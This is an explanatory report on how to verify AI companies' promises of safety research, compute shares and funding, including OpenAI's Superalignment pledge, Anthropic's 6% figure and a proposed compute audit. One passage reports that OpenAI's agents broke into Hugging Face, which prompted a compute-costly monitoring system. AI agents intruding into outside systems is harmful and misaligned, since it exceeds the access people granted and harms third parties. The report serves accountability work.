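| Closest to research on social risks | Safety research and privacy | Safety research, mainly on catastrophe | Disclosure of use and impact |
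| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 of 100 |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 of 100 |

A company's score depends heavily on the questions asked. IBM, for example, had the highest score for transparency but only 53% on the White House commitments, with no points for red-teaming, protecting model weights or bounties. A company can be very open about how it built a model while publishing little about these practices. The two scores are about a year apart, so IBM may have improved in the meantime, but the difference in subject is probably the larger reason for the gap. The AI Safety Index doesn't include IBM.

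The largest developers, by contrast, rank lower on the transparency index than on the White House scores. The six companies with the highest White House scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. Membership earned them points because the scorers accepted the forum as a way of sharing information about risks. The transparency index covered five of the six and placed them in the middle.

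Two rankings from December 2025 placed xAI differently. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition of the AI Safety Index on 2 December. That edition ranked xAI fourth of eight with a D, while the transparency index put it joint last. A D is a poor grade, so the two assessments agree more than the ranks suggest. xAI came fourth mainly because the companies below it had done slightly worse.

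OpenAI also ranks above Anthropic in the White House scores but below it in the AI Safety Index. The White House scores differ by only one yes, which is too little to rank the companies by, given that the scorers initially disagreed 117 times. The Index's experts rated the two companies further apart, for example giving Anthropic a B and OpenAI a C for governance and accountability, and they used evidence from a year and a half later.

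None of the three scorecards was designed to check whether a company did the social research it had promised, but they are still useful for finding documents and spotting companies that disclose very little. Outsiders working from public documents can ask better questions than the scorecards did. They can't learn many more facts, though, because only an assessor with inside access could find work the company never published.

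### Questions that fit the promise

A checker who wanted to score "prioritize research on societal risks" could start from the heading that Wang and colleagues left aside. Five questions would cover most of it:

1. Since signing, has the company published a study of bias or discrimination in AI?
2. Has it published a study of AI and privacy?
3. Has it published a study of another social risk, such as job loss or manipulation?
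4. Has this research begun or grown since the company signed?
5. Has the company shown that this research has priority over other research?

The possible answers should be "yes", "no" and "not disclosed". A "no" should require evidence that the company didn't keep that part of the promise, such as an admission that it had dropped a project. Many companies would probably get "not disclosed" on the last question, which would show that outsiders can't tell whether they kept that part of the promise. The checker should report the five answers separately, since an average would again let a company make up for missing research on one risk with research on another.

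The criteria for what counts as research need as much care as the questions. If a study must have a method and findings, OpenAI's safety framework and Nvidia's toolkit would no longer count. Adobe's fairness paper might still count, but it surveys existing research, so the checker would have to decide beforehand whether a survey is enough. It seems reasonable to accept a survey as research, while noting that Adobe's contains no new evidence about the company's own products.

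The checker also needs a rule for dating papers. OpenAI researchers and a co-author released an estimate of how language models might affect different occupations in March 2023, four months before the company signed. A journal published it in June 2024. If the checker uses the journal's date, OpenAI gets a yes on the third question for work it had finished before making the promise. The date of first release is better, and the checker should choose this rule before looking at any company's papers. A second person should then score a few companies to see whether the rules produce the same answers.

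## Checking a promised share of computing power

A promise with a percentage in it looks easier to score than a promise to "prioritize" research. Computing power (compute) also requires physical chips and leaves a trail of electricity bills and invoices. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (R&D). An outsider may therefore be able to verify the total, but the share that goes to safety is much harder to verify. A chip looks the same from outside whether it is used to test a way to control AI or a way to make AI more powerful, so the reported share depends on how the company labels its own work.

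Safety compute here means computing power used for research on making AI systems safe, such as alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous behaviour. Capability compute is used to make models more able, for instance by experimenting with training methods, producing training data and training the models. Some research serves both purposes. Companies also use a great deal of compute to answer customers' requests, which counts as neither safety nor capability compute.

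### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Their goal was to work out within four years how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), includes two versions of a promise to give this work a share of OpenAI's computing power. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it added "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as solving superintelligence alignment.

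Few research promises by AI companies are this specific. OpenAI named a topic, a resource, a baseline and a period, and said it planned to share the results broadly. It also admitted it might not succeed.

OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but readers soon lost sight of that baseline. The South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Even Leike left out the words "secured to date" when he posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A year later, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

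The promise also covered only one risk. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and overreliance, and promised no compute for those. Even if the company had delivered the full 20%, that would not show whether it had studied job loss.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Kahn had spoken to six people familiar with the team's work.

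According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team far less than 20%. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

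The six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They may also have resented how OpenAI treated the team. But Leike had already written publicly, under his own name, that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports their account of a shortage but not the percentage. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman then returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

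The sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for chips. If so, the team had to compete with everyone else for compute in ordinary budget meetings, and OpenAI had never set aside the promised 20%. An assessor with inside access could check for this by asking whether the promise appears as a line in the compute budget and who can overrule it.

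The team did some of the promised research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### OpenAI's later account

OpenAI replied to the senators in the summer of 2024 that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period". It said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company rather than one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment.

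The 2023 announcement partly supports this account. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so one can reasonably accept that the 20% never belonged to the Superalignment team alone. But those teams were supposed to work on superintelligence alignment, and "AI safety" is much broader. It could include making the current version of ChatGPT safer, which the announcement listed as separate, existing work. "Multi-year" is also looser than four years. OpenAI's answer to the senators on this point included no figure for the compute it had allocated so far, so they could not check whether it was keeping even this broader promise.

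### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. It might also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled that every July. Doubling keeps the numbers easy and is not an estimate of OpenAI's growth. The table shows how many units would go to alignment under each reading, with the share of that year's capacity in brackets. The last column is the version in the headline.

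| Year beginning in July | Total capacity | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 | A fifth of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2024 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 40 (20%) |
| 2025 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 1 (0.25%) | 80 (20%) |
| 2026 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) | 160 (20%) |
| All four years | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 300 (20%) |

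Under the most generous reading, alignment researchers get 15 times as much compute as under the least generous. After the company's capacity has doubled every year for three years, 20 units are 2.5% of it and 5 units are about 0.6%. If capacity tripled every year instead, they would be 0.7% and 0.2%.

"Secured" is ambiguous too. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using in July 2023, or also chips it had ordered but not yet received. If the orders were as large as the existing capacity, counting them would double the promised amount. The announcement didn't include a total in chips or chip-hours, so an outsider couldn't work out the amount under either meaning.

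In 2026, The New Yorker put the team's share of compute at 1–2%. The "1% or 2%" in Kahn's article is a separate figure, which one source used only as an example of a possible schedule. If The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute while the team existed, the team got well under half of what an even spread of 5 units a year would have given it. But that is roughly what the team would have received in its first year if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute at the end.

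A late schedule would have been plausible, because OpenAI planned to first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and only then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. On this reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027, four years after the announcement. But nobody has described OpenAI telling the team that its compute would come later, and the company disbanded the team within a year. There is good evidence that OpenAI let the team down, but not enough to prove that it broke the literal promise. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much of that it has since used for superintelligence alignment.

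### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July had gone to safety work. It had not promised a particular share. The company counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

The baseline is R&D compute alone. Safety research would have taken 3% of the company's total compute that week if R&D took half of it, and 4.5% if R&D took three-quarters.

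Anthropic also needed a rule for research that serves both safety and capability, such as training on human feedback. If compute advanced both equally, the company counted it as capability work, and it therefore called its figures conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. The choice of rule can greatly affect the reported share. For example, a company might spend 4% of its research compute purely on safety, 10% on work that serves both purposes equally and 86% on capability. It could report a safety share of 4% under Anthropic's rule, 9% if it split the mixed work in half or 14% if it counted all of that work as safety. Percentages from companies that use different rules therefore aren't comparable.

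One week's figure may not be typical, because companies start and stop large training runs. If safety research uses a steady 6 units a week and capability research uses 94, the safety share is 6%. If a large run then ends and capability research falls to 54, the share rises to 10%, even though safety research has gained no computing power. A company could also wait to see the figures and then report a week that makes it look good. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and 6% is not an impressive figure, but a company can remove the suspicion by announcing the weeks in advance or reporting all of them. Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly, so later figures should show whether July was typical.

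Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni reports it as the safety share of research that AI itself carried out. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, also reports that about 12% of the compute for AI-led R&D went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven R&D made up 12% of all R&D compute. Ghaffary, for Bloomberg, described 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources as going to "safety monitoring", which changes both the baseline and the kind of work.

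The first reading is very probably right. It appears in most of the reports and fits Ghaffary's remark that the share depended on the type of research. But all these journalists worked from the same post, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Anyone quoting the 12% should take the definition from Anthropic's own page.

The two percentages can't be added, because the 6% figure already includes AI-driven research. If safety took 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and 6% of all research compute, AI-driven research used at most half of the total. Otherwise, its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. Safety must also have taken less than 6% of the research compute that wasn't AI-driven.

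Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. This is a fair point, since reading a model's answers for signs of deception takes far less compute than training the model. But any company with a low share could use the same defence. The defence would be more convincing if the company also gave the share of its researchers who work on safety, because a company that devoted 6% of its research compute and 30% of its researchers to safety would look different from one where both figures were 6%.

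For now, the 6% is Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators monitor such measurements. If they do, they could usefully start by reviewing a sample of the projects the company labelled as safety work to see whether they agree with the label.

### Other developers

Anthropic wants its competitors to publish similar numbers, though it acknowledges that no standard method exists yet. Any figures from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would need the same checks on the baseline, the sample and mixed work. Such figures seem unlikely, because computing power was among the subjects developers disclosed least about in the December 2025 transparency index.

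Large companies are more willing to talk about their total computing power than about how they divide it. Alphabet and Meta report their capital spending to investors, and xAI has publicised the size of its Colossus data centres. These figures can help a checker estimate how much compute a company has, but not what share of it safety researchers were allowed to use.

### OpenAI's other 20%

In August 2026, OpenAI published another figure of about 20%, unrelated to its 2023 promise. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers.

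This number is an overhead, so if the monitored work uses 100 units of computing power, the monitoring uses another 20, or a sixth of the combined 120. Monitoring would be a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power if the system covered only part of the company's work. For example, if the company used 100 units before adding monitoring and monitored 30 of them, the monitoring would need 6 more, or just under 6% of the new total.

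Monitoring also isn't research, because it is meant to catch agents that misbehave today, while the Superalignment team was supposed to discover how to control much more capable future systems. Monitoring might produce data that researchers can use, but a company could run it for years without learning how to build safer models. This distinction matters because OpenAI's answer to the senators referred to "safety efforts" across the company, which could easily include monitoring. If OpenAI says it has fulfilled the 2023 promise, it should publish how much of the compute went to research.

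| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promised 20%, 2023 | Research on superintelligence alignment, or later "AI safety" | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, with no schedule |
| Anthropic's 6%, 2026 | Safety research, without work that served capability equally | Compute for AI R&D | 13–20 July |
| Anthropic's 12%, 2026 | Safety research within AI-driven R&D | Compute for AI-driven R&D | 13–20 July |
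| OpenAI's 20% overhead, 2026 | Monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work, before monitoring | While the system runs |

### How an audit could work

Amodei's call to slow AI development has led to more detailed proposals for accounts of how companies use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies move compute away from capability research and prove that they have done so. In one of its examples, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. The same accounts would let someone check whether a company gave safety the share of compute it promised.

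Their method has four steps.

1. **Log everything.** The company records every job it runs, measured in GPU-hours (one hour on one AI chip). For a research job, the log includes its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It also links to any jobs or AI agents that the first job started, so that research can't disappear into a chain of agents.
2. **Classify the work.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip is worth more than an hour on an old one. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The company also estimates how much compute stood idle.
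3. **Publish the result.** This could happen every two weeks. Besides the totals, the company would publish its method, its estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. It would choose these projects at random, with larger projects more likely to come up.
4. **Bring in an auditor.** A third party verifies the published figures.

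Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish:

| Use of compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |

In this invented example, non-capability research is 4% of the company's total compute but about 6% of its R&D compute (4 out of 68). A company could honestly report either number, which is why Anthropic's baseline matters. Misuse checks are also separate from research in the example, and a checker should keep OpenAI's monitoring separate in the same way.

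Dean and Larsen's rule for mixed work is stricter than Anthropic's. They count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also improves safety. Under Anthropic's rule, a project that mainly improved safety and slightly improved capability would presumably count as safety. The stricter rule makes sense for verifying a slowdown, because otherwise a company could keep making its models more powerful and call the work safety research. It is less suitable for judging a promise to do safety research, since it could exclude a lot of useful work. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define the boundary precisely and that there are many edge cases.

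### How a company could relabel its work

Dean and Larsen are especially worried about misclassified capability work and compute used outside the company's own accounts. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, because once a company has a target, its staff have reason to resolve every doubtful case in the way that helps meet it.

For example, researchers might train a model to find mistakes in computer code. They could describe the project as a tool for supervising AI, and it may well be one, but the same training could also improve the company's next coding product. The log would correctly record the chips, the hours and the owner, but only someone who understood the project could challenge the researchers' description of it.

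A company can also raise its reported safety share by running capability research elsewhere and not counting it. Suppose it uses 6 units of computing power for safety research and 94 for capability research. If it runs 30 of those 94 on a partner's chips and leaves them out of its accounts, the reported safety share rises from 6% to 8.6%. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state that they aren't doing this, which would at least make it harder for a company that did to claim it had misunderstood.

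The random sample of projects gives outsiders some chance of catching mislabelled work. If 10% of the compute in the non-capability category is mislabelled, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is about 45%. But readers would have to recognise the mislabelling from a description written by the company, so the chances of catching it are lower. An auditor who can read the code and question the researchers would be more likely to catch it.

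Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have too much to gain by cheating. With additional measures, they expect auditors to limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a fall in capability research from 66% to 20% of compute, but it might be useless for checking a small promise about safety. In their example, non-capability research gets only 4% of compute. The error would exceed that share if it means six percentage points of total compute, and would roughly equal it if it means 6% of the capability share. An auditor of a safety promise would need to examine the safety projects directly, though there should be far fewer of them.

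The consequences of a false report also matter. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or reports with stronger legal liability. They argue that a chief executive and board who faced penalties would check the numbers more carefully themselves. This seems right, although penalties wouldn't stop executives determined to deceive, or staff who hid work from them. Including the figures in financial disclosures would also be a large change from current practice, since even the draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave investors no figure for safety spending.

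### Why compute says little about social research

It is reasonable to ask about compute when researchers need to train or run large models. The Superalignment team needed to, and its members regarded the refusals of their requests for compute as a serious obstacle. Most research on social risks needs other things. A study of job loss needs employment records, company surveys, and economists who can separate the effect of AI from that of a recession. A study of discrimination in hiring may need the cooperation of employers and applicants.

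Even an experiment with a chatbot may use hardly any compute. Suppose 2,000 people each exchange 20 messages with a model so that researchers can measure whether it changes their opinions. The model has to write 40,000 replies, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably writes that many within seconds. The researchers would need much longer to design a fair comparison, recruit the participants and survey them again a month later. If a company ran ten times as many of these experiments, its recorded compute use would barely change.

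Some research on social risks does use a lot of computing power. Anthropic uses AI to analyse millions of conversations for its Economic Index, and researchers can test a model for bias by running it on huge numbers of slightly varied questions. But it isn't clear that a company would count this as safety compute. The categories that Anthropic gave as examples don't include economics, and evaluation could include tests for bias or mean only tests for catastrophic risks. Under Dean and Larsen's system, a study of job loss would probably count as non-capability R&D, where it would be hard to see among much larger projects.

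A rise or fall in the share of computing power a company uses for safety is therefore poor evidence of whether it is studying manipulation or job loss. Someone checking a promise about these risks should ask how many people work on the question full time, what training they have, and which of the company's data they may use. If the company has promised experiments, the number of participants would be more informative than the number of chips.

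## Checking promised money and programmes

Most research on social risks spends more on salaries than on computing, so checking its funding is usually more informative than checking its compute. Funding also leaves records outside the company, because someone else receives the money. A pledge has to go through five steps before it produces any knowledge, and each step needs its own evidence.

| Step | Record that proves it | What remains unknown |
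|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A dated post or press release | Whether the company has set any money aside |
| Budget | Accounts, a board decision or a contract with the fund's manager, few of them public | Who will receive the money |
| Award | A list of recipients with amounts | Whether the money has arrived |
| Payment | The funder's tax form, or confirmation from the recipient | What the recipient did with it |
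| Result | A paper, dataset or report that names the grant | How good the work is |

American nonprofits file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. One of its schedules lists the American organisations that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose of each grant. Companies file no public equivalent, so if Anthropic pays a university directly, the grant does not appear on any public tax form from Anthropic. Charities that receive such money can also leave donors' names out of the public copy of their own returns. The checker then has to rely on recipients' announcements and on the acknowledgements in papers, where researchers normally name their funders. Searching those acknowledgements for a fund's name is a quick way to find the research it paid for.

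Tax forms also take a long time to appear. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December can, with an extension, file as late as the following November. If it promises to spend money between one March and the next, the spending falls into two tax years, and the second form may appear more than a year and a half after the spending deadline.

### The four programmes in Brin's letter

Sergey Brin attached no money to the four initiatives he listed in 2018, so a checker can only look at what the initiatives did. A text copy of Alphabet's page can break off after "are as follows", before the list, in which case the reprint in Pulse is the more complete record. Saving such a page as a screenshot or PDF helps guard against this.

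The first item, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), was a blog post from June 2016, already almost two years old. It announced one technical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper set out five practical problems, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score without doing the task its designers wanted. Researchers have cited it very widely, so it was a real result, but it had no staff or budget that Google could later have maintained or cut. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later co-founded Anthropic.

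DeepMind Ethics & Society, launched in October 2017, came closest to Brin's questions. Its research themes included economic impact, fairness and the misuse of AI. It also supported public consultation, including work with the RSA, a British charity, on involving citizens in decisions about AI. DeepMind appears to have stopped using the unit's name by the early 2020s, but DeepMind researchers published a long survey of the social risks of language models in 2021 and another on AI assistants in 2024. A search for the old name alone would miss this later work. The papers show that the company kept studying the subject, but they don't show what the original unit achieved.

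Google started PAIR, its People + AI Research initiative, in July 2017 and has kept the name. In 2018 it released the What-If Tool, which lets developers change a model's input data and compare how the model treats different groups of people. PAIR published a guidebook for designers in 2019. The tool and the guidebook address two of Brin's questions, on fairness and on understanding what a system is doing. They mostly help people who build AI, and an economist would learn little from them about employment.

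The Partnership on AI also still exists. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016, and it became a separate nonprofit with many other members. It has published a critical report on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and guidelines on sharing AI's economic gains. Because it is a nonprofit, its tax forms show its income and spending, though not how much came from Google. Its influence is harder to establish. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes.

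Alphabet's next annual letter, by Sundar Pichai, mentions none of the four programmes. Neither does the December 2019 letter in which Brin and Larry Page gave up their executive posts. But two of the programmes continued after those letters, so a company's silence about a programme isn't evidence that it has closed, though it is a reason to check whether it is still running.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

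The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received 26% of the company in the restructuring of October 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Observer. That month it committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", its term for work on reducing the risks of AI. It didn't say how quickly it would grant the money, and still hadn't by December, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

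The foundation set no deadline for spending the $25 billion, so nobody can show that it is late. At $1 billion a year, the money would last until 2050. The foundation also didn't say how it would divide the money between curing diseases and AI's risks, so it could spend only $1 billion on AI's risks and still keep its promise.

In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes. This shorter-term figure is much better than the first pledge because it can be checked in March 2027. But "invest" is a weak verb, since it could cover projects that the foundation runs itself as well as grants. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story, reported a pledge to "grant out" the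 money. The foundation later called the same figure a "commitment" in one post and a "goal" in another.

The nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP's report on its tax filings. Spending $1 billion a year would be more than 130 times that amount. The nonprofit's listed expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its main work into a for-profit subsidiary.

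At least two of the 2024 grants were for research on AI's risks. Observer found that $1 million went to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on superalignment, the problem that OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team worked on. Together they made up about a quarter of the year's grants. If the foundation spent the same share of its new $1 billion on such research, the total would be over $250 million.

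The foundation has announced the new money in pieces:

| Announced in 2026 | Amount | Area | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $100 million | Life sciences | Grants announced |
| May | $250 million | Jobs and the economy | Programme announced, first projects to follow |
| Soon after | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Foundation "working to finalize" the grants |
| October | $50 million | Community organisations | 163 recipients named |

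The first and third rows come from *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who heads the resilience programme. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, citing Reuters, reported the jobs programme. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the community groups.

The April and October grants alone come to $150 million, or 15% of the $1 billion, about halfway through the year. This is a minimum, because SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens, has also announced a $17.2 million grant from the foundation for its detection work, and there may be others that only the recipients have publicised. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that it was "well on our way" to the $1 billion, but did not give a running total in that post.

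None of that $150 million was specifically for studying social risks. The life-science grants pay for research that uses AI against diseases such as Alzheimer's. The community grants are unrestricted, so a food bank or local newspaper could study how AI affects its neighbourhood, but it could equally spend the money on learning to use a chatbot. Both kinds of grant are legitimate uses of the foundation's money, but neither should count towards a promise to study AI's harms.

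The money for such studies has to come mainly from the other two programmes. In the resilience programme, the work on young people will begin with independent research into how AI affects their development and relationships, and the work on model safety includes research and outside testing. Much of the rest concerns protection, such as cleaning indoor air of pathogens and defending computer systems better. The jobs programme also combines labour market research with help for people who are losing work. A checker should ask how much of each programme's money is for research, because the totals of $130 million and $250 million also cover much other work.

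Progress on both has been hard to follow. Zaremba wrote that the foundation would share its resilience grants publicly "soon", but none of the ten newest headlines on its news page in early November announced them. The foundation listed jobs and economic impact as one of four areas in March, but left it out of the areas it named in August and the three "initial priority programs" on its home page in October. This doesn't show that the foundation has dropped the $250 million, because Zaremba had described the economic work as a separate programme, and the August list, which began with "including", may not have been complete.

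The foundation has a reasonable excuse for some delay. In August it was still hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations, and a new funder that rushed to give away $1 billion would probably make poor choices. In September Not For Private Gain, a frequent critic of OpenAI, conceded that the nonprofit had made progress towards its philanthropic goals, "if perhaps slowly". The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by then, so a shortage of staff seems more likely to limit its giving than a shortage of wealth, though it would still need to turn some of its shares into cash.

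The foundation has a better record on its smaller promises. In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million to nonprofits and community groups. It awarded $40.5 million to 208 organisations that December, and OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced the remaining $9.5 million in 2026. Adding the two figures shows that the full amount went out, which is a simpler check than most of the other pledges here allow.

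The foundation's next tax forms will show whom it paid and how much. But Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP, cautioned that the forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. A $5 million grant listed as "AI research", for example, could fund a study of job loss or a new drug-discovery model. To find out which, the checker has to read the recipient's project page or paper.

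### Anthropic's economic research funding

Anthropic's first plan, in June 2025, was to give small research grants totalling at most $2.5 million. A grant of $10,000 to $50,000 might pay for a survey or a doctoral student's analysis of existing employment data, but it wouldn't pay for following thousands of workers for several years.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, at least 80 times the maximum possible cost of the original grants. Anthropic calls the fund an "evolution" of the earlier programme and says it will pay for "major research trials and program evaluation on promising public policies". The original grants were for studying how AI affects the economy, while the new fund is mainly for studying what governments could do about those effects. Both count as research on a social risk, but someone checking Anthropic's promise to investors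 that it would study economic disruption should count them separately.

Trials of public policies are expensive partly because somebody has to pay for the policy itself. Giving 4,000 laid-off workers $10,000 each for retraining would cost $40 million, not including the analysis. The fund's $200 million might support only a handful of such trials if it covers the courses, but could support dozens if governments pay for the courses and Anthropic pays only for the evaluation.

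On its July 2026 progress page, Anthropic doesn't say how many years the $200 million will last, who will choose the projects or how much of it is cash. It also doesn't name any recipients. The fund was a month old then, so the lack of a list of awards wasn't a sign of failure. The small grants had been on offer for a year, long enough for some of the recipients to have results.

The choice of judges matters more here than for most funds because Anthropic sells a product that may replace workers, and a trial could show that the losses are large or that a popular remedy doesn't work. Anthropic would give good evidence that it was willing to hear such results if it let a panel of outside economists make the final decision and let recipients publish whatever they find. Registering each trial publicly before it starts would also help, because outsiders could then notice if unwelcome results were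 never published.

Readers can also confuse the research fund with Anthropic's $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, which appears on the same page. The partnership provides grants, Claude credits and technical support over four years for global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility. Almost all of this is work with AI rather than research on its risks. Anthropic also mentions $200 million in its prospectus, in connection with economic disruption, but this is probably the research fund again.

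### Smaller funds

Smaller funds are often easier to trace, especially if several organisations are involved. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund has more than $10 million, and one round gave over $5 million to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals.

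OpenAI's $1 million grant to this fund appears in its nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, so a checker can match the company's contribution to a fund that announces its own grants, which is rarely possible. The Meridian Institute was only the fund's first manager, and the fund went on to choose new projects. Observer's description of the recipient as a fund "at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded" could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the fund had closed.

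The AI Safety Fund is meant to support research on the most capable models, including independent tests of what they can do. It is good evidence that its sponsors have followed through on promises to fund outside safety research, but little evidence that they have done so for research on jobs or discrimination. The fund is also tiny compared with its sponsors' revenue.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the institute kept its existing selection process and that OpenAI said its money would not influence it. Total support for the fund rose to more than £27 million, and most projects are to receive between £50,000 and £1 million. Having the institute select projects addresses the worry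 that a company will choose its own critics, but a funder can still influence researchers who hope for more of its money later.

Google's Digital Futures Project is closer to the broad questions in Brin's letter. Google announced it in September 2023 with $20 million from its charitable arm, Google.org, for think tanks and universities to study AI's effects on work, security and government. It named its first recipients at the start, including the Brookings Institution and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the future of work, so it was clear much sooner than with most of these announcements that recipients had been chosen. Google gave only the total, however, so a checker would have to ask each recipient how much it received and which publications the money paid for.

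### How a headline figure misleads

If a pledge sets no time period, nobody can show that it is late. The $25 billion pledge is the clearest example, and Anthropic's progress page also gives no period for its research fund. The foundation's $1 billion pledge and Anthropic's partnership with Gates both have a period, whatever their other faults.

Some companies count services as if they were cash. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes an offer of AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services. This is separate from the foundation's $1 billion, and it isn't a research fund. Model credits help researchers who need the model. But their face value is a retail price, which may be well above the company's cost of providing the service,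 and recipients may not use them all.

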